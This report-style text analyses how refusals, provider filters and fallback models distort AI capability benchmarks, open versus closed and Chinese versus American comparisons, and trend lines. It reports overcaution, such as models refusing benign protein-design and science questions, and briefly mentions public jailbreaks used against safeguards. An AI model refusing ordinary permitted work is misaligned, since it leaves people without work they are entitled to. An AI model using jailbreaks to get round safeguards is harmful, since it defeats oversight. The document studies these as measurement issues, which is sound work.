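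With one try at each of 162 tasks and a success rate near 60%, the standard error is about 4 points, so the spread among the open-weight models, from 59.3% (96 successes) to 63.6% (103), is weak evidence of how they rank. A standard error that size is far too small to explain a gap of 60 points.

The wording of the requests is a subtler problem. On the same 50 tasks, the researchers added one of four short statements about who the user was and why they were asking. GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek hardly changed. Opus 5.5 accepted fewer safe requests with every statement, and its acceptance rate fell from 53.4% to as low as 37.0%. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, and its refusal rate on risky requests fell from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%. Changing how a benchmark's prompts describe the user and purpose could therefore noticeably change the measured gap between open and closed models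 for some services.

Finally, the vulnerabilities are public, and Exploit-DB contains finished attacks on many of them. A model may have seen some of these in training. The random secrets prevent it from reciting a memorized answer, but they don't stop it from reusing a remembered technique. Such reuse would raise scores for all models that attempt the tasks, and there is no obvious reason it would help the open-weight ones more.

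### SaferAI's unfinished benchmark

Refusals can also leave a model without a score. SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, evaluated GLM-5.2 on offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

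An evaluator in this position can fill in the table in several ways, which lead to different conclusions. Suppose an open-weight model scores 50%, one closed model scores 55%, and a second closed model would score 70% but refuses too often to finish. If the evaluator leaves the second closed model's cell blank, the open-weight model appears to trail the best closed model by 5 points, when the true gap is 20. If the evaluator enters a zero, the open-weight model appears to lead the strongest model by 50 points. A score over only the tasks the model attempted has the selection problem described in the previous section, and it may rest on very few tasks.

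A missing score also affects averages. If cyber is the hardest column in the table, a model with no cyber score is averaged over only the easier subjects, so it looks better than a model that was tested on every subject. Missing scores also affect estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because a closed model with no score can't serve as the earlier model that an open-weight model matches. The estimate then depends on which closed models were permissive enough to finish the tasks.

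The SaferAI result shows how easily a summary can omit this. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. But SaferAI had to abandon its cyber benchmark of Opus 4.7, so the cyber comparison with that model must rest on partial results, other tests or the comparison with GPT-5.5, each of which would support a weaker claim.

Some evaluators might fill the gap with published scores. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists CyberGym scores of 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview (which Anthropic released only to selected users), 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 78.8% for Opus 4.8. These scores make it unlikely that Opus 4.7, the version before Opus 4.8, failed SaferAI's benchmark for lack of skill. But using them in a comparison means mixing test conditions. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 84.8% with Tencent's software, which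 would put it above Mythos Preview, although CAISI found that GLM-5.2 falls well short of the strongest closed models.

Developers' own tables have the same weakness. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. That score is slightly lower than the one Tencent got from the older GLM-5.2. To judge whether GLM-5.3 is more skilled than Fable 5, one would want to know which agent software each model ran in and how many of Fable 5's failures were refusals.

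### CAISI's count of messages before a block

CAISI counted how many messages, up to 300, a model completed before a refusal or block, and averaged the count over 10 tasks from ExploitBench. In these tasks, a model tries to build an attack on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The closed models ran with their public safeguards, while GLM-5.2 ran with no added filter and never refused.

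This design avoids several problems in *CyberDualEval*. CAISI ran its agent tests in Inspect's agent program, so the software varied less between models. The count also distinguishes a service that blocks a task immediately from one that allows 200 messages and then stops.

The message count comes from only ten tasks on one piece of software, which is a narrow sample. An average of 150 messages could mean that every task stopped halfway, or that half of them stopped immediately and the rest ran to the end. A user would get nothing in the first case but might get several finished attacks in the second. The count also doesn't measure success, since a model that makes no progress for 300 messages still gets the highest possible count. In the separate capability test on all 41 ExploitBench vulnerabilities, GLM-5.2 reached only about a fifth of the intermediate capabilities that earn credit, and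 the closed models did much better with their outer filters off.

Open-weight models can refuse cyber requests. In its other cyber test, CAISI sent each model 30 single requests that stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when they came with a public jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards. The same model completed every ExploitBench run without refusing, although the task was to develop real attacks. So stated intent triggers GLM-5.2's safeguards, while technical work mostly doesn't. The requests in *CyberDualEval* are also technical, and GLM 5.3, the next version, refused none of them.

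The size of the refusal gap therefore depends on the kind of request. The gap may be small on openly malicious questions. It is close to its maximum on hands-on security work with no stated motive, where some closed services refuse everything and some open-weight models refuse nothing. Such work makes up most of the capability benchmarks that people use to rank models.

### What a user can get, and which model is better

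These tests show a fairly clear difference in access between open-weight and closed models. In the versions and settings tested, none of five leading closed services provided a demonstration of a known flaw when asked. The open-weight models succeeded on about 60% of the risky requests whose results could be checked. One run per request is enough to support this conclusion because the difference is so large and the refusals so uniform. The difference could change quickly, though, since a provider can loosen a filter without changing the model, and some offer fewer restrictions to verified customers.

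The tests provide much less evidence about which model is more capable. Five closed models refused every risky request, so *CyberDualEval* provides no evidence about their skill at demonstrations and attacks. Opus 5.5 beat DeepSeek on explanations, which suggests that the closed model is more capable. Government tests that reduced or removed the effect of refusals also point towards closed models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 about as good on narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

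Among the closed models in the study, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to attempting the tasks. It refused fewer than a tenth of the demonstrations, but it scored 41.4% on the checkable risky requests, about 18 points below the weakest open-weight model. This gap doesn't establish a difference in skill, because the 162 requests include 86 attacks, which Terra refused much more often. In the 50-task experiment, it refused 31 of 50 attack requests when each started in a fresh session. Terra could have caught up with the open-weight models if it had solved a good share of the attacks it refused, but nobody knows whether it would have.

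For people who defend computer systems, access to a model can matter more than its capability. Hugging Face said that its analysis with GLM-5.2 took hours, where such work usually takes days. SC Media reported that the company advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run on their own machines, and to vet it before an incident. This prevents a provider's filter from locking them out and keeps the attacker's data and any stolen credentials inside their own network.

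Attackers have the same access, and people disagree about whether they or defenders gain more from it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders; a hospital, for example, can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. Refusal rates and success rates can't resolve this disagreement, since *CyberDualEval* counts a working attack the same whoever asked for it.

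## Differences between developers and between countries

Even closed models from companies in one country differ in what they refuse. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as creativity and moral instruction. They sent the requests to twelve closed models from four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so neither openness nor country can explain the differences between the models.

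The researchers then looked at refusals on the roughly 44,000 requests where the answers diverged most. OpenAI's o3 refused flatly more often than the other models, while the Claude models usually gave at least some explanation. The OpenAI models gave far more flat refusals on chemical risks than on other topics. On biological risks, Claude 4 Opus stood out because Anthropic ran a classifier around it that targets biology. One request the classifier blocked was for a study plan in synthetic biology. The researchers picked these requests for disagreement, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But they suggest that policy alone could make a chemistry test and a biology test rank the same two companies differently.

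### RefusalBench: the same task at three levels of risk

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, measured these differences more carefully by holding the task fixed and changing only how dangerous its subject is. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design. The prompts in a set ask for the same kind of work, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, and differ in the target:

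- In the benign prompt, it is a human protein with no biosecurity flags.
- In the borderline prompt, it comes from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- In the dual-use prompt, it is a toxin, or it comes from an organism that the US government regulates as a potential weapon or that requires the highest level of containment.

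In May 2026 they ran each prompt five times on 18 frontier models and, as a control, on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta. Other language models graded the answers. A "strict refusal" is an answer that declines outright or deflects to a different or narrower task. The table shows strict refusal rates for eight of the models. Its last column, Youden's J, is the dual-use rate minus the benign rate.

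| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0.379 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 0.4% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 0.064 |
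| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.013 |

Anthropic's four models produced 2,223 strict refusals, about 55% of the total for the 18 models that the main panel of judges graded. After adjusting for task type and risk level, the researchers estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times higher for an Anthropic model than for the others. The 95% confidence interval is about 6 to 78 after accounting for similarity among answers from the same model.

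The researchers attribute this to Anthropic's service as a whole, not to the models' weights. The judges assigned the same reason, safety policy, to 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals, which looks more like a few standard templates than case-by-case reasoning. The researchers also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts that any well-behaved model should decline, and every Anthropic refusal of those was a content-filter block.

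The concentration partly reflects the choice of models, since the panel contains four from Anthropic and only one from Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 refused more than any Claude model, and GPT-5.5 refused more benign prompts than three of the four. Anthropic's service therefore refused much more than a typical provider's, but other developers had models that were just as strict.

### Why a ranking by refusal rate misleads

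Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, but it refused harmless prompts almost as often as dangerous ones. A ranking by refusal rate would misleadingly make it look like the most careful model. J is 0 for a model that refuses every prompt or none. Grok 4.20 had the highest J because it rarely refused harmless prompts, although it ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

J also depends on which prompts count as dangerous. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so it is debatable whether a model should refuse them. When the researchers used the 15 openly harmful prompts as the dangerous class instead, Nemotron's J rose from 0.064 to 0.889, while GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 0.379 to 0.064. Nemotron refuses most openly harmful prompts and helps with most of the others, while GPT-5.4 Mini does something closer to the reverse.

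Refusal rates can also leave out partial answers. On dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a strict refusal rate of 17.0%, compared with 81.7% for Grok 4.20, but each model fully complied with 16.2% of the prompts. Gemini partly complied with another 64.3%, leaving out substantial parts of the answer or hedging. On a capability test that needs a complete solution, these partial answers could lower Gemini's score nearly as much as outright refusals, and its refusal rate would not explain why.

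The most important result for comparing capabilities is probably that models refuse different tasks. On benign human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme, and every request to make a protein more stable. GPT-5.5 was strictest on writing analysis scripts, refusing 97% of prompts across all three risk levels, while three of the Claude models refused 47% to 48%. DeepSeek R1 rarely refused, and nearly all the prompts it refused were about scripting. Its pattern of refusals correlates negatively with that of every Claude model.

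The mix of tasks in a biology benchmark affects which developer loses the most points to refusals. A benchmark made up of enzyme design would penalize Claude models heavily, and one made up of scripting would penalize GPT-5.5 more than most Claude models, though neither penalty would reflect a difference in skill.

Refusal rates can also depend on the evaluator's instructions. Weidener and colleagues reran part of the benchmark on five models with four different system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request), one of which told the model to refuse when in doubt. The overall refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three models changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A cautious system prompt might therefore barely affect one company's score but sharply lower another's.

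### CAISI's safeguard tests of Chinese and American models

For its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI sent Chinese and American models a private set of sensitive biology questions. Other models graded whether each answer fully complied, and CAISI counted how many keywords from a question-specific list appeared in it. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

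The biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counts as fully compliant. The test therefore provides good evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards but none about how much biology the model knows. As described in the previous section, GLM-5.2 mostly refused cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose but accepted hands-on exploit work, so the claim that Chinese models refuse less is true only for some kinds of request.

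CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, found a much larger gap. DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models. The four US models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. If the 8% is a simple average over all four, gpt-oss responded to at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. Open weights alone would then not explain the gap, because the US open-weight model responded to far fewer requests than the Chinese one.

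The two research groups seem to disagree about which Chinese developer is stricter. In *RefusalBench*, Z.ai's GLM-5 refused 3.3% of prompts and Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6%. In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered least often of the Chinese models, and CAISI lists Kimi K2.6 among the models in its security and safeguard tests. The questions differed, and GLM-5.2 is newer than GLM-5, but how the models were accessed may matter more. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any added filter, while *RefusalBench* used public services, where Moonshot or a hosting company could have blocked requests before they reached the model. If so, most of Kimi's refusals would disappear for anyone who downloads it.

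### Refusals on political subjects

Developers also restrict political content, where differences between countries are easier to demonstrate. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the US, China and the open-weight community. They changed only the setting of a political request, placing it in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. These models were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people organize than requests that merely express an opinion, even when the organizing was peaceful and supported the government.

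A model's general caution can't explain this result, because each model serves as its own control. However, the average gap between Chinese and American models depended on which models the researchers included. They also stress that a model's country of origin can't be separated from its training data, architecture and alignment choices, so their experiments can't show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals.

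Liu and colleagues found that models shifted from refusing towards deflecting in Chinese. A refusal detector that searches for apologies would count some of those deflections as answers, so a study could find fewer refusals in Chinese even if the models were no more helpful.

In its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI asked questions in four languages and calculated the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the model's answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI calls this a censorship score, but it measures agreement, not refusal, so a model that declined to answer would presumably look uncensored.

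Political refusals can also distort scores on safety tests. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed media. Models that declined or removed the harmful claim got a higher integrity score. To find out why models declined, the paper also tested them on 50 harmless political facts and 50 well-grounded claims critical of China. The table shows how often each model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

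| Model | State-backed claims | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GLM-5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open-weight) | 78% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash was much more willing to promote state-backed propaganda than factual criticism of China. Kimi K3 looks fairly safe judging by the first column alone, but part of its good score comes from avoiding a subject. GLM-5.2 behaved more like the American models. Claude Opus 5 was cautious about politics in general and slightly less cautious about China, so its low figure in the first column is also partly due to its general caution.

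Some of these political refusals come from the provider. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before Kimi K3 could respond. Those blocks account for at most 27.5 points of Kimi K3's 64-point drop between harmless and China-critical claims, so the model itself must have declined or watered down many of the remaining prompts. DeepSeek's service has also had a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit that sent 646 politically sensitive topics, almost all in Chinese, to DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. For some of them, the service returned an error message instead of an answer.

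Political refusals lower a model's score on a test of factual knowledge. A model that won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests gets questions about them wrong, even if it could have answered correctly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) starts from the premise that Chinese models suppress such knowledge, and uses them to study how to elicit it. The effect on a broad test should be small. If 10 of 1,000 questions concern sensitive Chinese politics and a model refuses them all, it loses at most one percentage point. On a test devoted to modern Chinese history, the same policy could dominate the result.

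### When a refusal raises the score

A refusal can raise a model's score on a safety test and lower it on a capability test. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, tracks models from 15 developers and gives higher scores to those with stronger safeguards. According to its *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 in its report for the third quarter of 2025. The closed models that refused every attack request in *CyberDualEval* and scored zero belong to the same two families. By May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the field, so public versions of models were probably losing more points to refusals on capability tests.

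Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses its biology and chemistry tasks to measure both what a model knows about hazardous subjects and how readily it refuses to share that knowledge when asked inappropriately. The 2026 edition does the same. Measuring both is a good idea as long as the results are reported separately. A single risk score would rate a knowledgeable model that refuses the same as an ignorant one that answers, even though the two pose very different risks if someone can remove the refusals.

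Refusals can lower a model's rating on leaderboards based on human preferences. Users of these sites compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, and the site converts the wins into ratings, often on the same scale that CAISI uses. If a model that would otherwise win half of its comparisons against equally good rivals refuses 10% of prompts and loses all of those votes, its win rate falls to 45% and its rating falls by about 35 points. At a refusal rate of 2%, the rating falls by only about 7 points. These figures are hypothetical, and the loss would be smaller if some voters preferred the refusals.

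### Taking "country" apart

In Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 panel, all eight Chinese models were open-weight, and all five closed models were American. Country of origin and openness are similarly linked in CAISI's table for GLM-5.2.

American open-weight models help to separate the two effects. The table groups the models in *RefusalBench*, except the one European model, by range of strict refusal rate.

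| Group | Benign prompts | Dual-use prompts |
|---|---|---|
| American closed models (10) | 0% to 76.6% | 1.3% to 100% |
| American open-weight models (Llama 3.3, Nemotron 3 Super) | 0% to 0.4% | 0.4% to 6.8% |
| Chinese models except Kimi K2.6 (5) | 0% to 6.0% | 0% to 14.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |

Apart from Kimi, the Chinese models have refusal rates similar to those of the American open-weight models. All the American models with high refusal rates are closed, but several closed models from Google and Amazon refused very little. Weidener and colleagues compared benign refusal rates by country and found no significant difference (p = 0.39), although they warn that the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

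The country averages depend on a few models. On benign prompts, the American models refused 22.2% on average and the Chinese models 16.8%. The Chinese average falls to 1.9% without Kimi, and the American average falls to 1.9% without GPT-5.5 and the four Claude models. The difference between the national averages mostly reflects how many strict models each country has in this panel.

Political refusals follow a different pattern. In Quelle and colleagues' tests, the two American open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, complied with China-critical claims nearly as often as with harmless ones (drops of 0 and 6 points). Compliance fell by 55 to 78 points for Kimi K3 and the two DeepSeek models. Having open weights can't explain that gap. The developer's country explains it better, but compliance fell by only 7 points for GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese, so the individual developer matters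 too.

Comparisons of capability also depend on which American model is chosen. In CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5 scored 33.5 points higher than Kimi on Cybench (73.5% to 40.0%), while the open-weight gpt-oss scored 9.5 points higher (49.5%). Kimi beat gpt-oss on CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, by 50.5% to 42.2%, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 83.8% to 71.2%. So the American lead is large between each country's best models but mostly disappears in this table between open-weight models. CAISI's table does not separate refusals from failures, so it doesn't show how much of either Cybench gap comes from refusals.

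Gpt-oss is also an imperfect control because OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed. Comparing only open-weight models therefore sets the best Chinese models against American models that are not the country's best. That is the right comparison for someone choosing a model to download, but it understates what American developers can build.

The comparison lacks a closed Chinese model as a control. If such a model refused biology questions as often as Claude does while the same developer's open-weight models did not, the provider's service would be the likely cause. If it refused as rarely as DeepSeek V3.2, a difference in national or company policy would be more likely. Evaluators would also need to keep the language constant and test open-weight models both on their own servers and through the developer's service, because Kimi's results suggest that one model name can cover two quite different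 refusal policies.

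## Successive versions of one model and trend lines

A trend line for one product family holds the developer and country constant, and usually the models' openness too. Refusal policy can still change, because developers often adjust their safeguards between versions. Such a change bends the line even if the models' skills improve steadily.

### How a changing refusal rate bends a line

Suppose a developer releases four versions at equal intervals, and each can solve 20 percentage points more of a test than the one before. The developer also tightens its filters as the models become more dangerous. If the refused tasks are a random sample of the test, the formula (1 − r) × c gives these scores:

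| Version | Latent capability | Refusal rate | Score as deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 32% |

The measured score peaks at version 3 and then falls by 10 points, although the models' skill kept rising. The distortion starts before the peak. The score rises by 16 points and then by only 6, so a forecaster who saw the first three scores might conclude that progress was levelling off.

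Version 4 could not have beaten version 3, however skilled it was, because it refused 60% of the test and so could score at most 40%, while version 3 scored 42%. The measured score falls whenever the share of tasks attempted shrinks by a larger proportion than the success rate on those tasks grows. Between versions 3 and 4, the success rate grew by a third (from 60% to 80%), but the share attempted shrank by 43% (from 70% to 40%).

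Loosening a filter has the opposite effect and can make a small gain look like a breakthrough. Suppose three versions have latent scores of 50%, 52% and 54%, and the developer cuts the refusal rate from 60% to 10% just before the third release. The measured scores are 20%, 20.8% and 48.6%. If the refusal rate had stayed at 60%, version 3 would have scored 21.6%, so skill accounts for 0.8 points of the jump and the policy change for the other 27.

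### Two product lines that fell to zero

In *CyberDualEval*, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 21.6% of the risky requests that the researchers could check, and the later Opus 5.5 succeeded on none. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded on 41.4% and GPT-6.1 Terra on none. The newer services scored zero because they refused every such request, so a chart of these scores would wrongly suggest that both companies' models had lost all their offensive cyber skill.

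A flat trend line can also hide a change in refusal policy. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored zero on the risky requests, but Saebo and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol used an average of 26,533 tokens before refusing, while GPT-6.1 Sol used 262. For the two Terra models, the average fell from 367,169 to 1,538.

Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78.1% of the checkable safe requests it accepted, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60.3%. This suggests that the newer model is more skilled, the opposite of what the risky requests seem to show. However, Opus 5.5 accepted only explanation requests, while Opus 4.8 also accepted a few demonstrations. The gap may therefore partly reflect easier tasks, as in the earlier example of a model that attempted only easy ones.

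According to the published figures, Opus 4.8 accepted 11 of the 157 low-risk demonstration requests and 66 of the 273 high-risk ones. Its "refusal quality", which is the share of safe requests accepted plus the share of risky requests refused, minus one, was 0.554. To reach that score, it must have accepted at least 380 of the 587 safe requests. Only 11 of those were for demonstrations, so at least 369 were for explanations, which means it refused at most 61 of the 430 safe explanation requests.

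The assumptions most favourable to Opus 4.8 are that all 61 of those refusals fell among the 190 checkable explanations, that it would have solved every one of them, and that it failed all 11 of the demonstrations it accepted. Even in this far-fetched case, it would have solved about 145 of the 190 explanations, roughly level with the 147 that Opus 5.5 actually solved, so refusals are very unlikely to explain the newer model's lead.

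Opus 5.5's lower default reasoning setting probably favoured the older model. On the other hand, Opus 5.5 may have seen more published write-ups of these vulnerabilities in training, which would raise its score without making it better at finding new flaws. The 18-point gap is several times larger than the noise expected from single runs. The comparison therefore supports the modest claim that Opus 5.5 is better at explaining known flaws.

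A conditional comparison is harder to interpret when refusals come partway through the work. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, tested Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. When the model answered, it avoided many reasoning errors that Opus 5 made. But on most of LatchBio's benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. The median run among these had executed four commands before the refusal, and 40% of these runs had opened a file of biological data. If the content of a file can trigger the filter, two versions may receive identical prompts but refuse different tasks, depending on which files each one opens. A version that goes straight to the relevant data could then refuse more tasks than a less capable one.

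### Scores that include another model's answers

Fallback complicates trends further, and Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented example. Anthropic (2026) describes it and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 automatically answered any flagged prompt. The API, which most evaluators use, refused flagged prompts and let evaluators choose whether to retry them on Opus 4.8.

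If a share f of the tasks goes to the older model and those tasks are typical of the test,

blended score = (1 − f) × new model's score + f × old model's score.

If a new model falls back to the previous version on a fraction f of tasks, its measured gain over that version is (1 − f) times the true gain. Fallback therefore flattens a trend without reversing it, and the effect is small when f is small. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on a composite "Intelligence Index", recorded fallback for Fable 5 on about 8% of the index's tasks and on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Fable 5 still beat Opus 4.8 by more than 7 points on that exam. Nearly all of this lead must come from the other 91% of questions, since Opus 4.8 answered the flagged ones in both cases.

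The effect can be large on a single subject. Vals AI, another evaluation company, published scores for Fable 5 both with Opus 4.8's answers included and with refusals counted as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on the GPQA Diamond science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second by the first method, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th by the second.

Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the 37.6-point difference between those two scores, or about 40% of the correct answers behind the 93.18%. Fable 5 must have refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions and answered between 89% and 100% of the rest correctly. Neither published score measures how much science Fable 5 knows. Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who looked only at the index would have missed the problem.

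The GPQA result also implies that a successor with the same scientific knowledge as Fable 5 but no refusals would score at least 33 points higher when refusals count as failures, a gain that could be mistaken for a breakthrough. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* says that Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 5, addressed many users' complaints about Fable 5's frequent fallbacks and refusals on benign science questions. A chart that counts refusals as failures would mix this policy change with any gain in Opus 5's skill.

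A better fallback model can also raise a score. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists 80.52% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists 85.02%, with both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Vals AI also gives a score of 79.03% for the newer model, counting fallback-assisted tasks as failures. The newer model used a fallback on 23 of the 267 tasks, and the two scores imply that 16 of those 23 succeeded.

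The 4.5-point gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 includes up to 6 points of help from other models. The older fallback would have provided some of that help, so the fallback upgrade probably contributed much less, but the published numbers don't show how much less. Comparing Fable 5's blended 80.52% with Fable 5.1's stricter 79.03% would even suggest that the model had become slightly worse.

The labels that index makers put on these scores vary:

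| Evaluator and model | What happened to flagged tasks | How the evaluator presented the score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 answered | Model page names the fallback |
| Artificial Analysis, Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answered | "Claude Opus 5 (max)", with the fallback mentioned in the release notes |
| Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answered | Fallback described in the text beside the score |
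| Vals AI, Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 answered | Two scores, with and without the fallback's answers |
| Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 took over | Separate results for untouched tasks and for all tasks |

Artificial Analysis does not label fallback consistently even across its own pages. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* includes "Opus 4.8 Fallback" in the model's name. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* lists the model only as "Claude Opus 5 (Max)", although the announcement of its result, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), says at the end that the tests ran with fallback enabled. A reader who downloads the scores for a chart would see only the Fable 5 score marked as a blend.

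It is also hard to tell whether the share of fallback answers is rising or falling. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens for Fable 5.1, but the 8% figure for Fable 5 is a share of tasks. If flagged tasks need shorter answers than the others, 8% of tasks could amount to 4% of tokens without any change in the filter.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that a closed model's score may be lower when every available provider blocks a question, but that the effect is not material. That is plausible when fallback is enabled, because another model then answers most of the blocked questions. With fallback disabled, up to 8% of Fable 5's tasks would have failed, and the model led Opus 4.8 by only about 3.5 points on the index at launch.

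Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with verifiable results, compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 ran without help. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. Over all tasks, including those diverted to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 passed 22.0%. The first comparison is the better guide to progress between the two Claude models because both faced the same tasks without help, though it covers only work that the filter allowed. The reported figures are not quite consistent. Agents' Last Exam reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but a pass rate of 17.6% on the diverted tasks would give 22.0% overall only if those tasks made up about 15% of the test.

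Some models are missing from trend charts because they were not evaluated. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the private questions. A trend line drawn without Fable 5 would connect the model before it directly to the one after.

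A model's refusal policy can also change while its name stays the same. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, so any score measured with the filters on describes the service only as it was on the test date. The revision log of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 refers to a "prior version" of some safeguards, so the company has apparently changed them at least once since release. Two evaluators who test "Claude Fable 5" a month apart may be testing different refusal policies, and a third who repeats the test later may be unable to reproduce either result.

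Revising a test can also create an apparent trend. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 64.9 in June 2026, 60 in July and 62 in September because it revised the index in between. Opus 5 scored 61, then 63, then 44 on a later edition. None of these shifts reflects a change in the models, so a trend line needs scores from a single edition of the index, with refusals treated the same way throughout.

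### Why a refusing model can vanish from the line

Analysts often fit a trend only to the models that set records, because a line through every release would mix the best models with small and cheap ones. CAISI does this in its charts of American and Chinese capability. It counts a model as "frontier" if its estimated ability exceeds that of every earlier model from the same country. It then fits a straight line to these models by least squares, starting with OpenAI's o1, which it treats as the first frontier model to reason at length before answering.

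In the invented series, the rule drops version 4, because its measured 32% is below version 3's 42%. On CAISI's ability scale, if all the tasks are equally difficult, a line fitted to the latent scores rises by about 159 points per version. A line fitted to all four measured scores rises by only 37 points per version, and one fitted to the three record-setting scores rises by 92. The rule removes the most misleading point, but the line through the remaining points still understates progress by about 40%, because versions 2 and 3 set records despite refusing some tasks.

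The rule can also make progress appear to have stopped. While strict models fail to beat the old record, the chart shows no new frontier model, and the next one on the line may be a release whose developer loosened the filter. The line then tends to follow the most permissive of the strong models. CAISI does draw the dropped models as open circles, so readers can at least see that they exist.

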